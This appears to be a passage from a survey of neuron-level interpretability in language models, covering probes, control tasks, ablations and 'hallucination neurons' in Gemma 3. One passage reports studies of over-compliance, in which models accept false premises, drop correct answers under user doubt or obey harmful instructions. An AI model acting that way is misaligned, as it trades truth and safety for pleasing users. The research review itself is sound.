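The ranking helps a lot for parts of speech but very little for CCG, where a random fifth of the dimensions does almost as well as the highest-ranked fifth. The paper concludes that information for complex tasks is spread across more dimensions.

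The gap between the top and bottom columns is partly built in. To choose λ₁ and λ₂, the researchers searched for the values with the highest score

S = 0.5(A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5(A_none − A_λ)

A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies with only the top or bottom 20% of dimensions, A_none is the accuracy of a probe without regularisation, and A_λ is the accuracy with the regularisation values being tested. The search therefore favours values that produce a large gap between top and bottom. The accuracy with random dimensions isn't part of the score, so comparing the top column with the random one is fairer than comparing it with the bottom one.

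The best-known result comes from retraining the probe on the top-ranked dimensions alone. For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, the probe reached 95.86% accuracy with 400 dimensions, against 96.04% with all 9,984. With XLNet, a transformer of the same size, 400 dimensions did slightly better than the full set (96.49% against 96.13%). To come within half a point of the full probe, BERT needed 1,000 dimensions for chunking and 1,500 for CCG.

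All of this leaves BERT unchanged. The 400 dimensions are enough for a probe, as a few dozen were enough to detect machine-written text.

### Control tasks

A probe is a trained model, so it might learn the task from its training data and rely little on the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be a preposition and "the" always a plural noun. These tags follow no grammar, so the probe can only memorise the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

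On part-of-speech tagging from ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A neural probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have reached its accuracy on the real task largely by memorising. Dropout, a common way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity, but a much smaller hidden layer did.

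Selectivity can also change which layer ranks higher. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would explain its higher accuracy.

In BERT, the part-of-speech probe had a selectivity of 14.45 with all 9,984 dimensions and 31.68 with the top 400, which implies control accuracies of about 82% and 64%. The smaller probe is thus less able to memorise, and *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* treats its higher selectivity as evidence that the neuron selection works. But the smaller probe also has about 25 times fewer weights, so some of the gain would probably appear with any 400 dimensions.

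This check also has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answer to a random task. The random tag depends only on the word, so a representation that identifies the word contains all the information the probe needs. High control accuracy may reflect how clearly the representation encodes words as well as how much the probe can memorise.

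Researchers still use control tasks on larger models, adapting them to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will recover the answer. Copying states from early in a chain of reasoning works more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in its main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1.

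Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present.

### Three rankings and two probes

Antverg and Belinkov identify two problems with the usual test of a neuron ranking, in which a probe is given the top-ranked neurons and its accuracy is taken as the quality of the ranking. A good probe may succeed even with a bad ranking, and the test measures only what information is encoded, not whether the model uses it. They studied both problems in frozen multilingual BERT, on 13 grammatical attributes in nine languages, using the representations from layers 2, 7 and 12. Not every language marks every attribute, which leaves 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

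They compared three rankings. The linear ranking sorts neurons by the average size of their weights across all labels. They dropped the step-by-step procedure of Dalvi and colleagues because it gives each label the same number of places in the ranking, even when one label depends on ten neurons and another on two.

The Gaussian ranking comes from Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. For each label v, such as "past tense", they fit a multivariate normal distribution, with mean μᵥ and covariance matrix Σᵥ, to the vectors of the words with that label. The probability of the label for a new vector h is then

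p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ) / Σᵤ p(u) N(h; μᵤ, Σᵤ)

where the sum runs over all labels u. The advantage of the normal distribution is that the probe for any subset of dimensions is already contained in the full one. Deleting the other entries from μᵥ and the other rows and columns from Σᵥ gives the right distribution without any retraining. The ranking can therefore start with the single most informative dimension and keep adding whichever one improves the predictions most. With a neural probe, choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions this way would take about 38,400 training runs. Across 36 languages, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that 35 dimensions on average captured a reasonable amount of the information about an attribute.

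The third ranking, which Antverg and Belinkov introduced, involves no probe, and they call it probeless. They compute q(z), the mean vector of all words with label z, and score the dimensions by

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels and the absolute value applies to each dimension separately. For an attribute with two labels, this is just the distance between the two means. The score ignores how much a dimension varies within each label. A dimension with means of 0.8 and 0.2 and a standard deviation of 3 outranks one with means of 0.3 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, although only the second separates the labels. It is no surprise that probeless was usually behind the other two in the probing tests.

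Antverg and Belinkov paired each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe, and the choice of probe could outweigh the choice of ranking in either direction. In some combinations, including most of those for part of speech, the Gaussian probe using neurons in random or even reversed order beat the linear probe using its own best neurons. The Gaussian probe was less selective in every combination, which suggests that it memorised words. Memorising helps with part of speech because function words such as pronouns have fixed tags.

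In other combinations the Gaussian probe failed, sometimes scoring lower than always guessing the most common label would, and the linear probe beat it even when using neurons from a random or reversed ranking. The few informative dimensions in these cases were not normally distributed, which violates the Gaussian probe's basic assumption.

The rankings can still be compared by holding the probe fixed. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used few neurons, but its own ranking was better with more neurons. This may be partly because the Gaussian method chooses neurons greedily, so it finds good small sets but can miss the best larger ones.

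Later work confirms that the amount of information found in a set of neurons depends on the probe. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) compared probes on the same random sets of ten BERT dimensions. Its new type of probe extracted more information than a linear probe from 99% of the sets, and more than a Gaussian probe from half of them.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, tried to avoid the problem by using voting across ranking methods, hypothesizing that neurons selected by several methods carry more important information. The methods shared over 60% of their top neurons, and probeless agreed with the others most consistently. This agreement is some evidence that the neurons encode the information, but if all the methods rely on the link between activations and labels, they can agree on neurons that the model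 never uses.

### Zeroing and shifting dimensions inside BERT

To measure whether BERT uses the information its neurons encode, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked dimensions at one layer, let the remaining layers run, and recorded the word BERT predicted. They did this in English, Spanish and French. BERT could see every word in the sentence, so without any change it would usually reproduce the original word.

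They counted how often the prediction was wrong, and how often it was wrong in the intended way, keeping the dictionary word but changing the attribute's value. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts as an intended error, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" does not. Many errors but few intended ones would mean the ablation had damaged something other than tense.

In most cases, zeroing about 400 of BERT's 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not raise the error rate. When errors appeared, few were of the intended kind. BERT mostly produced common words such as "and", and after 600 to 700 dimensions were zeroed, it produced meaningless punctuation. The rankings gave similar curves, and in some cases zeroing in reversed order worked better.

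They then tried moving the dimensions towards another label. For a word with label z and a target label z′, the new value of each chosen dimension is

h ← h + α(q(z′) − q(z))

Here q(z′) − q(z) is the difference between the average activations for the two labels, and α is a coefficient that decreases logarithmically from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. Antverg and Belinkov tried maximum values from 1 to 12 and chose 8. Smaller values produced few intended errors, and larger ones produced more errors of both kinds.

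For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 dimensions in the probeless ranking made 49% of predictions wrong. The intended error, the right dictionary word with the wrong gender, occurred in 37% of all predictions. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions made 1% of predictions wrong, and none of them had the intended error.

A toy example shows why zeroing and shifting differ so much. Suppose 100 dimensions each have the value +1 on masculine words and −1 on feminine ones, and the later layers add them up and treat a positive sum as masculine. On a masculine word the sum is 100, and it stays positive even with 99 dimensions set to zero. A shift with α = 1 turns each +1 into −1, the value for feminine words, and it takes 51 shifted dimensions to make the sum negative. With α = 8, each shifted dimension moves by −16, to −15, so seven are enough, because 93 − 105 = −12.

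Zeroing thus removes evidence for the current label, but the remaining dimensions still determine the prediction. Shifting adds evidence for another label, and a large α makes each shifted dimension's contribution many times larger. The success of the shift shows that the later layers respond to these dimensions in the expected direction, but not that BERT depends on them in ordinary use, because the seven dimensions in the example are no more important than the other 93, and a value of −15 never occurs there naturally.

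The results also differ a lot between attributes. The table gives the share of predictions with the intended error at layer 2, with the number of shifted neurons in brackets. Both values are from the point where shifting more neurons brought little further gain.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
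| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| French tense | 10% (110) | 1% (90) | 13% (70) |
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |

The probeless ranking usually causes the most intended errors with the fewest neurons, though it also causes more errors of other kinds. The Gaussian ranking is the weakest at causing intended errors, even though it is the best at finding small sets of neurons for a probe. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear and probeless rankings do about equally well, and the Gaussian ranking again does worse.

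### From encoded to used information

The case that encoded and used information differ can be set out in four steps.

1. A probe can read a word's gender, tense or number from a few dozen dimensions of multilingual BERT.
2. If BERT relied most on the dimensions that suit a probe best, changing them would disturb the attribute in BERT's output more than changing others.
3. The Gaussian ranking finds the best small sets for a probe, but shifting its dimensions disturbs the attribute least.
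4. So a dimension's value to a probe is not a reliable guide to its use by BERT.

The Gaussian probe's memorising explains part of the result, as Antverg and Belinkov note, because the neurons it ranks highest may not be the most informative. But the ranking has some merit independent of that probe, since the linear probe also did best with it when using few neurons.

The second step has a bigger problem. The Gaussian method adds the dimension that contributes most beyond those already selected, so it skips dimensions that repeat information it already has. BERT may use both the selected and the skipped dimensions, in which case the method's ranking would do poorly in an intervention even if BERT used everything it encoded.

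The comparison in the third step also somewhat favours probeless, because the shift moves each dimension in proportion to the difference between the label means, and probeless ranks dimensions by that difference. For an attribute with two labels, no other set of 50 dimensions would receive a larger total shift. A fairer test would move each set by the same total distance. This bias doesn't explain why the linear ranking beat the Gaussian one, since neither ranks dimensions by the difference in means.

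The flat zeroing curves are even weaker evidence, since redundancy could also produce them. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so it may not have needed grammar to reproduce them.

Removing a property altogether gives better evidence of a gap between encoded and used information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's final layer, then removed from the representation the directions the classifier used. They repeated this until no classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. Each direction is a weighted combination of dimensions, so this method reaches information spread over many of them. BERT then predicted words from what was left. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

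| Property | Directions removed | Probe before removal | Word prediction, before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT's final step clearly uses parts of speech, since removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by about 4. Phrase boundaries are also easy to read from the representation, but removing them did not lower accuracy. Across the study's six properties, the rank correlation between the probe's accuracy and the damage from removal was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundary result shows that information can be easy to read from the representation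 without being used.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing. "Unused" therefore means unused from the tested layer onwards and for the tested output. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) examines whether information in a network affects how it responds to further training, which no test of current output can detect. This question doesn't apply to a frozen model because it receives no further training.

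The number of directions removed matters too. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 264 before a linear classifier could no longer recover the coarse parts of speech. A property can therefore be important to BERT yet barely affected by the loss of 50 dimensions. The flat curves for zeroing mainly reflect redundancy, so they don't contradict this.

The method removes only the information a linear classifier can find, and removing many directions can lower accuracy whatever information they carry. For labels of grammatical dependencies between words, the method removed 738 of 768 directions and cut accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also cut it to 12.3%.

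### Choosing neurons by their effect in larger models

One response to the gap is to select neurons by their estimated effect on the output and use a classifier only afterwards. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* does this with feed-forward neurons in Llama 3 8B, a decoder-only model. For thousands of unfinished sentences, the researchers estimated each neuron's contribution to the predicted word using integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. In each layer, they took the 5% of neurons with the highest scores on each sentence. From these, they selected the 100 that appeared most often for each of four word classes, then kept those whose appearances were linked to particular classes in a statistical test.

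Disabling these neurons changed the class of the predicted word in 59.2% of cases when the original prediction was an adjective, 46.3% for verbs, 37% for adverbs and 22.3% for nouns. Disabling random neurons changed it in less than 5% of cases for every class. The effect is much stronger than that of zeroing neurons in multilingual BERT, probably in good part because the neurons were selected differently. The random neurons are a weak control because neurons with high attribution scores may matter for any prediction. A comparison with equally high-scoring neurons that have no link to word class would show how much of the damage is grammatical.

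The paper also trained classifiers to predict the class of the next word based on which of the selected neurons had high scores. In the last layer, 97 neurons gave 91% accuracy. Unlike the activations used in ordinary probing, these scores are computed from the probability of the word that the model predicts, so the classifier's input already depends on the model's answer. The result is weaker evidence of what the activations encode than the same accuracy would be in BERT.

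*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) computes both kinds of score for each dimension of the attention heads' output. The first is how much the probability of the correct answer drops when the dimension is set to zero. The second is how much uncertainty about the label drops once we know which of eight ranges the dimension's activation falls in. The second score doesn't use the model's output, so the two rankings can differ.

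Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested how far such rankings can diverge. They used 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and a task of completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. They ranked every attention head in several ways. One ranking was based on how closely the differences in a head's output between eight patterns matched the differences in people's brain activity, recorded with scalp electrodes. A concept ranking was based on how consistently a head represents the abstract pattern across languages and question formats. An attribution ranking was based on an estimate of how much a head's output raises the probability of the correct answer.

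A head's resemblance to brain activity had almost no correlation with its estimated effect (0.017 on average). Pinier and colleagues then zeroed heads in the order of each ranking and subtracted the loss from zeroing the same number of random heads. This extra loss peaked at 42.6 points for the attribution ranking (with 12.5% of heads removed), 20.7 points for the concept ranking (19.5%), and 12.8 points for the brain ranking (24.5%).

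The concept ranking is the closest counterpart to a probe-based ranking, since it selects heads by what they represent. Removing its heads does more damage than removing random ones, but only about half as much as removing heads chosen by effect. Removing the brain-like heads also did more damage than random removal in 15 of the 17 models.

The models were more robust to losing "novelty" heads than to losing random ones. Novelty heads attend to the one symbol that appears only once, which is also where people tend to look. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 800 of them, nearly 16% of all heads, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50%. Novelty heads therefore contribute less than average to the task, even though their attention pattern is easy to describe.

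In the same model, Pinier and colleagues also removed 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the output of later concept heads with 100% accuracy, so a probe on those heads would not have detected the damage. The small effects in this study could be partly due to remaining heads that do the same work as the removed ones. The random heads were also not matched by layer, so some differences between rankings may come from the positions of the heads in the network.

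## Suppressing hallucination neurons in Gemma 3

Researchers can also use sparse probes, like the one Dalvi and colleagues used on grammar, to search for neurons that predict hallucinations, the fluent, confident but wrong answers that language models often give. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons are enough to predict hallucinations, and that scaling these neurons' activations changes the model's behavior. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the analysis on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, and on its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Ten neurons or fewer predicted hallucinations well on two of three question sets. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in one test and 0.9 in another, but much of the larger drop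 may be unrelated to which neurons they chose.

### How the probe chooses H-neurons

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers from the model to each question in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz set. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times, leaving out refusals such as "I don't know". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked the words that gave the actual answer. For each neuron j they then computed a contribution score,

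cⱼ = |aⱼ| · |Vⱼ| / |FFN(x)|

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation, |Vⱼ| is the length of its output weight vector and |FFN(x)| is the length of the whole layer's output. They averaged the score over the answer words and, separately, over the other words.

The probe is a logistic regression that assigns an example with scores x the hallucination probability σ(θᵀx), where θ holds one weight per neuron and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The training label is 1 for the answer words of a wrong answer and 0 for everything else, including correct answers, which makes the probe less likely to pick neurons that respond to any factual claim. Gao and colleagues trained the probe with the same kind of loss as Dalvi and colleagues, but without the squared penalty. This leaves the absolute penalty, which drives most weights to exactly zero. The H-neurons are the neurons with positive weights.

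Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on new examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the chosen neurons suppressed. This protects the model from damage, but it also favours sets of neurons that the model can lose without getting worse at TriviaQA, so a flat TriviaQA ablation curve would partly reflect how the neurons were chosen.

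In Gemma 3 4B, the procedure selected 0.01% of the neurons, or about 35. A probe trained on these neurons detected hallucinations with 76.9% accuracy on TriviaQA, compared with 62.0% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. Without retraining, it scored 71.0% on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, compared with 56.0% for random neurons. Probes worked similarly in most of the six models tested. The clearest failure was in Llama 3.1 8B, where the probe scored 43.1% on questions about things that do not exist, lower than the probe on random neurons.

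To test whether the neurons influence behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading text, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, or obeyed a harmful instruction. These rates generally rose with the factor, by about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want even when that compromises truth or safety. But they did not scale random neurons as a control, and none of the four tests measures how often the model answers ordinary factual questions correctly.

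### Why the probe keeps one neuron out of several copies

The absolute penalty finds a small predictive set of neurons but is poor at identifying every neuron that carries the signal. Suppose two neurons always have identical scores, and the best fit needs a total weight of 2 on them. The probe's predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights, so the penalty determines how that total is divided.

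| Weights on the two neurons | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 |

The absolute penalty (L1) is the same for all three rows. A squared penalty (L2) is lowest only when the weight is shared equally.

Real neurons are rarely exact copies, and under L1 even a slight difference decides which one gets the weight. If the second neuron's scores are 5% smaller, it needs a weight of about 2.1 to match a weight of 2 on the first, so putting all the weight on the first neuron gives the smallest penalty. In another sample of questions, noise could make the second neuron look slightly better, and the probe would choose that one instead. A neuron with a weight of zero may therefore still carry information about hallucination, and may have been left out only because a similar neuron was slightly more useful on the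 training data. Adding the squared penalty, as Dalvi and colleagues did, reduces this problem. The combination is called the elastic net.

### Detecting hallucinations with ten neurons

Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of 10,240 feed-forward neurons, so the probe chooses from 348,160 candidates. Cavus and colleagues ran it separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, which is 0.5 by chance.

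| Question set | Gemma 3: neurons | Gemma 3: AUROC | MedGemma: neurons | MedGemma: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 4 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 7 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 2 | 0.612 |

A second run on TriviaQA selected ten neurons and reached 0.820. Cavus and colleagues conclude that their detection results replicate the original ones and exceed them on TriviaQA and BioASQ. The replication is convincing for these two sets, but the claim that they exceed the original results is not, because it compares AUROC minus 0.5 with the original gap in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons, which is a different quantity. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of their probe, averaged over the two classes, was 71.2%, lower than the 76.9% that Gao and colleagues reported for the same model.

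The re-examination also labels refusals as incorrect answers, so a question that Gemma refused ten times would go into the hallucinated class, whereas Gao and colleagues excluded such questions. If BioASQ produced many refusals, part of the very high AUROC there could come from telling refusals apart from answers, which is much easier.

### Accuracy after suppression

Cavus and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by 0 or 2 and had the model answer 500 new questions, with five random seeds. They tested Gemma 3 on TriviaQA and MedGemma on BioASQ. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

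| | Gemma 3, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| H-neurons set to zero | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| H-neurons doubled | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| "Random baseline" | 48.2 | 50.4 |

The paper doesn't define the last row. It probably shows accuracy after suppressing the same number of random neurons in the same layers, since the paper describes such a control and reports that it did not reproduce the effect. If so, suppressing random neurons accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost on TriviaQA. The remaining 1.0 point, or five questions out of 500, is specific to the H-neurons.

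On BioASQ, the same reading means that suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while suppressing H-neurons lowered it by 0.9. Two thirds of this 2.7-point gap comes from an unexpected improvement after disabling random neurons. More likely, accuracy in this test varies by a point or two for reasons unrelated to the neurons, which is more than the drop from suppressing H-neurons.

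The figures 48.2 and 50.4 are also close to what a classifier would score by guessing between two equally common labels. If the row reports such a score, the table has no control for the suppression, and the share of the drop specific to the suppressed neurons is unknown.

Cavus and colleagues describe the effects as statistically significant (p < 0.001 on TriviaQA and p = 0.026 on BioASQ). The p-values come from McNemar's test, which checks whether the number of questions that change from right to wrong differs by more than chance from the number that change from wrong to right. The test compares the suppressed model with the intact one, not H-neurons with random neurons, so it can't show that the effect is specific to H-neurons. A 1.4-point drop from suppressing random neurons might also have been significant.

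The five seeds probably add little evidence. If each seed drew 500 new questions, accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, but the reported spread across seeds is only 0.3 to 0.9 points. The seeds therefore seem to reuse the same questions, and treating them as independent would make the p-values too small.

### Why the answers did not improve

The model answered slightly less accurately without the H-neurons, though one might expect the opposite if they caused hallucinations. There are several plausible reasons for the drop.

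Silencing neurons that are active when Gemma is wrong doesn't supply facts the model lacks. If it never learned who won a certain race, silencing them can at best replace one wrong name with another or with a refusal, and the automatic judge counts all of these as incorrect. Under the over-compliance account, accuracy should even fall, because a less compliant model would refuse more often, including on some questions it would have guessed correctly. To see any benefit, the researchers would have to count wrong answers and refusals separately, but the reported accuracy combines them.

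The selected set may also contain neurons that help the model answer correctly. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, whereas Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight. A neuron with a negative weight contributes more when the answer is correct, so zeroing it could remove a useful contribution. Cavus and colleagues don't report the signs of their weights.

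Finally, doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, and on BioASQ it did more harm than zeroing them. If these neurons pushed the model towards wrong answers, zeroing them should raise accuracy and doubling them should lower it. A drop in both cases is closer to the general damage that any disturbance might cause. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the model's general abilities survived the intervention.

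Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found an even smaller effect when they zeroed H-neurons in Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 200 questions in each of six fields, including law, finance and computer code. The hallucination rate rose by 0.19 percentage points, which was not significant, and tripling the activations had a similarly small effect. They call the neurons "reliable diagnostic markers" and doubt that so few neurons have much causal influence.

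The main exception concerns invented references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B list academic papers and checked every title, author, year, venue and identifier. They fitted an elastic net to 20 random halves of the data and kept only the neurons it selected in more than 60% of them. Suppressing 224 neurons linked to wrong titles raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. Suppressing the 78 neurons linked to wrong authors raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. But suppressing the neurons linked to wrong years and venues lowered accuracy on those fields.

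This is better evidence of an effect, but each condition covers only about 100 references, so the gain in titles is six or seven references. Oddly, disabling at most a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered the score by 16 points, which suggests that the measure is unstable. Unlike in a quiz, the model also chooses which papers to cite, so suppression could make it list better-known papers, which it remembers correctly, without improving its memory of any particular paper.

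### Five checks on the selected neurons

Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics for any study that attributes a behaviour to a few neurons chosen by a sparse probe. Three of them examine the selection within a single dataset. The authors describe the thresholds as rules of thumb.

| Check | Cause for concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with an unselected one | more than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
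| Average overlap between bootstrap selections | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top under L2 | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

In the correlation check, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out. This is what we would expect if the L1 penalty picked one neuron from each group of similar neurons. But the check has no baseline. With almost 350,000 candidates, most neurons might have at least one such partner, whether or not they have anything to do with hallucination. A correlation of 0.7 also means that two neurons share only about half of their variation, so it doesn't make them interchangeable.

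The bootstrap check tests how much the selection of neurons depends on the particular training examples. The researchers resample the training set with replacement, keeping its size the same, so some examples repeat and others are left out. They then refit the probe, and they repeat the whole process at least five times. They measure the overlap between two selections A and B by their Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one.

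An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten neurons means that they share six or seven. That is below the 0.7 threshold, which would require about eight, but far above chance, since two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one. Vaddi and Vaddi obtained nearly the same average, 0.467, by refitting their probes with different random seeds, and took it as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal. The probe repeatedly selects many of the same neurons, which supports their interpretation, but several of its selections could easily have been different.

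For the third check, Cavus and colleagues refit the probe with an L2 penalty and selected the same number of neurons by largest weight. These included only one of the ten original TriviaQA neurons and none of the four for NQ-Open. The L2 penalty spreads weight across groups of similar neurons, so each neuron in a group gets a small weight and the top of the ranking changes. The low overlap therefore results largely from the correlations already found in the first check and adds little independent evidence.

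The fourth diagnostic compares the H-neurons with random neurons from the same layers. Cavus and colleagues also suggest, but did not run, a harder control that would suppress other neurons from the H-neurons' correlated groups. If that did as much damage as suppressing the H-neurons, the particular neurons the probe picked would not be special.

Near-zero overlap between the neurons selected for different datasets and models is a cause for concern. In Gemma 3, the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Three neurons appeared in both the TriviaQA selection for Gemma 3 and the BioASQ selection for MedGemma. One of these, neuron 4146 in layer 16, also appeared in Gemma 3's BioASQ selection.

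A probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open, even though a new probe trained on those datasets chose mostly different neurons. This is easier to explain if many neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal. But Vaddi and Vaddi found that the average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a field to 0.563 across fields.

### Copies that the ablation leaves in place

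These diagnostics point to redundancy as the simplest explanation for the small effect. If hundreds of neurons carry some of the hallucination signal, zeroing nine leaves the rest active, as in the example of a hundred units that each predict the label. The L1 penalty makes this a bigger problem than it would be if the nine were chosen at random from the group. It avoids selecting two similar neurons, so the closest substitutes for each selected neuron are likely to be outside the set and still active after the ablation.

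A ranking meant for ablation should do the opposite and put similar neurons next to each other, so that ablating more neurons eventually removes whole groups. The larger sets that Chen and colleagues obtained with an elastic net come closer to this. That could be one reason their suppression had a larger effect, though the tasks and models also differ.

### Later layers that compensate

Neurons that encode nothing about hallucination can also hide the effect of an ablation through self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for the loss of an earlier part. The output then changes less than the lost part's normal contribution would suggest.

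*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model normally prefers the right name by a margin of 2.57. Ablating all three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight backup heads compensate for much of the loss. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

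Backup heads are hard to find because they may have almost no effect while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of ablating each head both in the intact model and with the three main heads already removed, then ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. An ablation curve based on a ranking from the intact model can therefore stay flat at first, then drop sharply when it reaches the backups.

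Newer work suggests that much of this compensation is present before any ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. They then changed the core's signal in steps. On their scale, λ = 1 is its normal value, λ = 0 is halfway between its values for a true and a false version of the statement, and λ = −1 is its value for the opposite verdict. For most of the later units they examined, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line,

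E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative. Units with a negative slope work against the core in normal use. One such neuron in Gemma 2 9B lowers the verdict margin by 2.1 in the intact model, and this opposition shrinks as the core's signal weakens. When an experimenter removes the core, the model loses the core's contribution but also loses some of the opposition to it. The net damage is smaller than the core's direct contribution, and no backup has switched on.

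The straight line matters because the contribution of a backup that switched on only after a loss would stay flat and then rise. Lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. The evidence covers only one task and units chosen for output weights that favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) supports the general idea, reporting that later layers correct earlier ones during ordinary processing, several times on nearly every token.

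Accuracy changes only when an intervention changes the model's answer, so it can hide large effects. In the same experiment, setting the core to its value for the opposite verdict removed 53% to 57% of the margin, a very large effect for one or two neurons. But the average margin stayed well above zero in all four models, so many of the verdicts would probably have remained correct.

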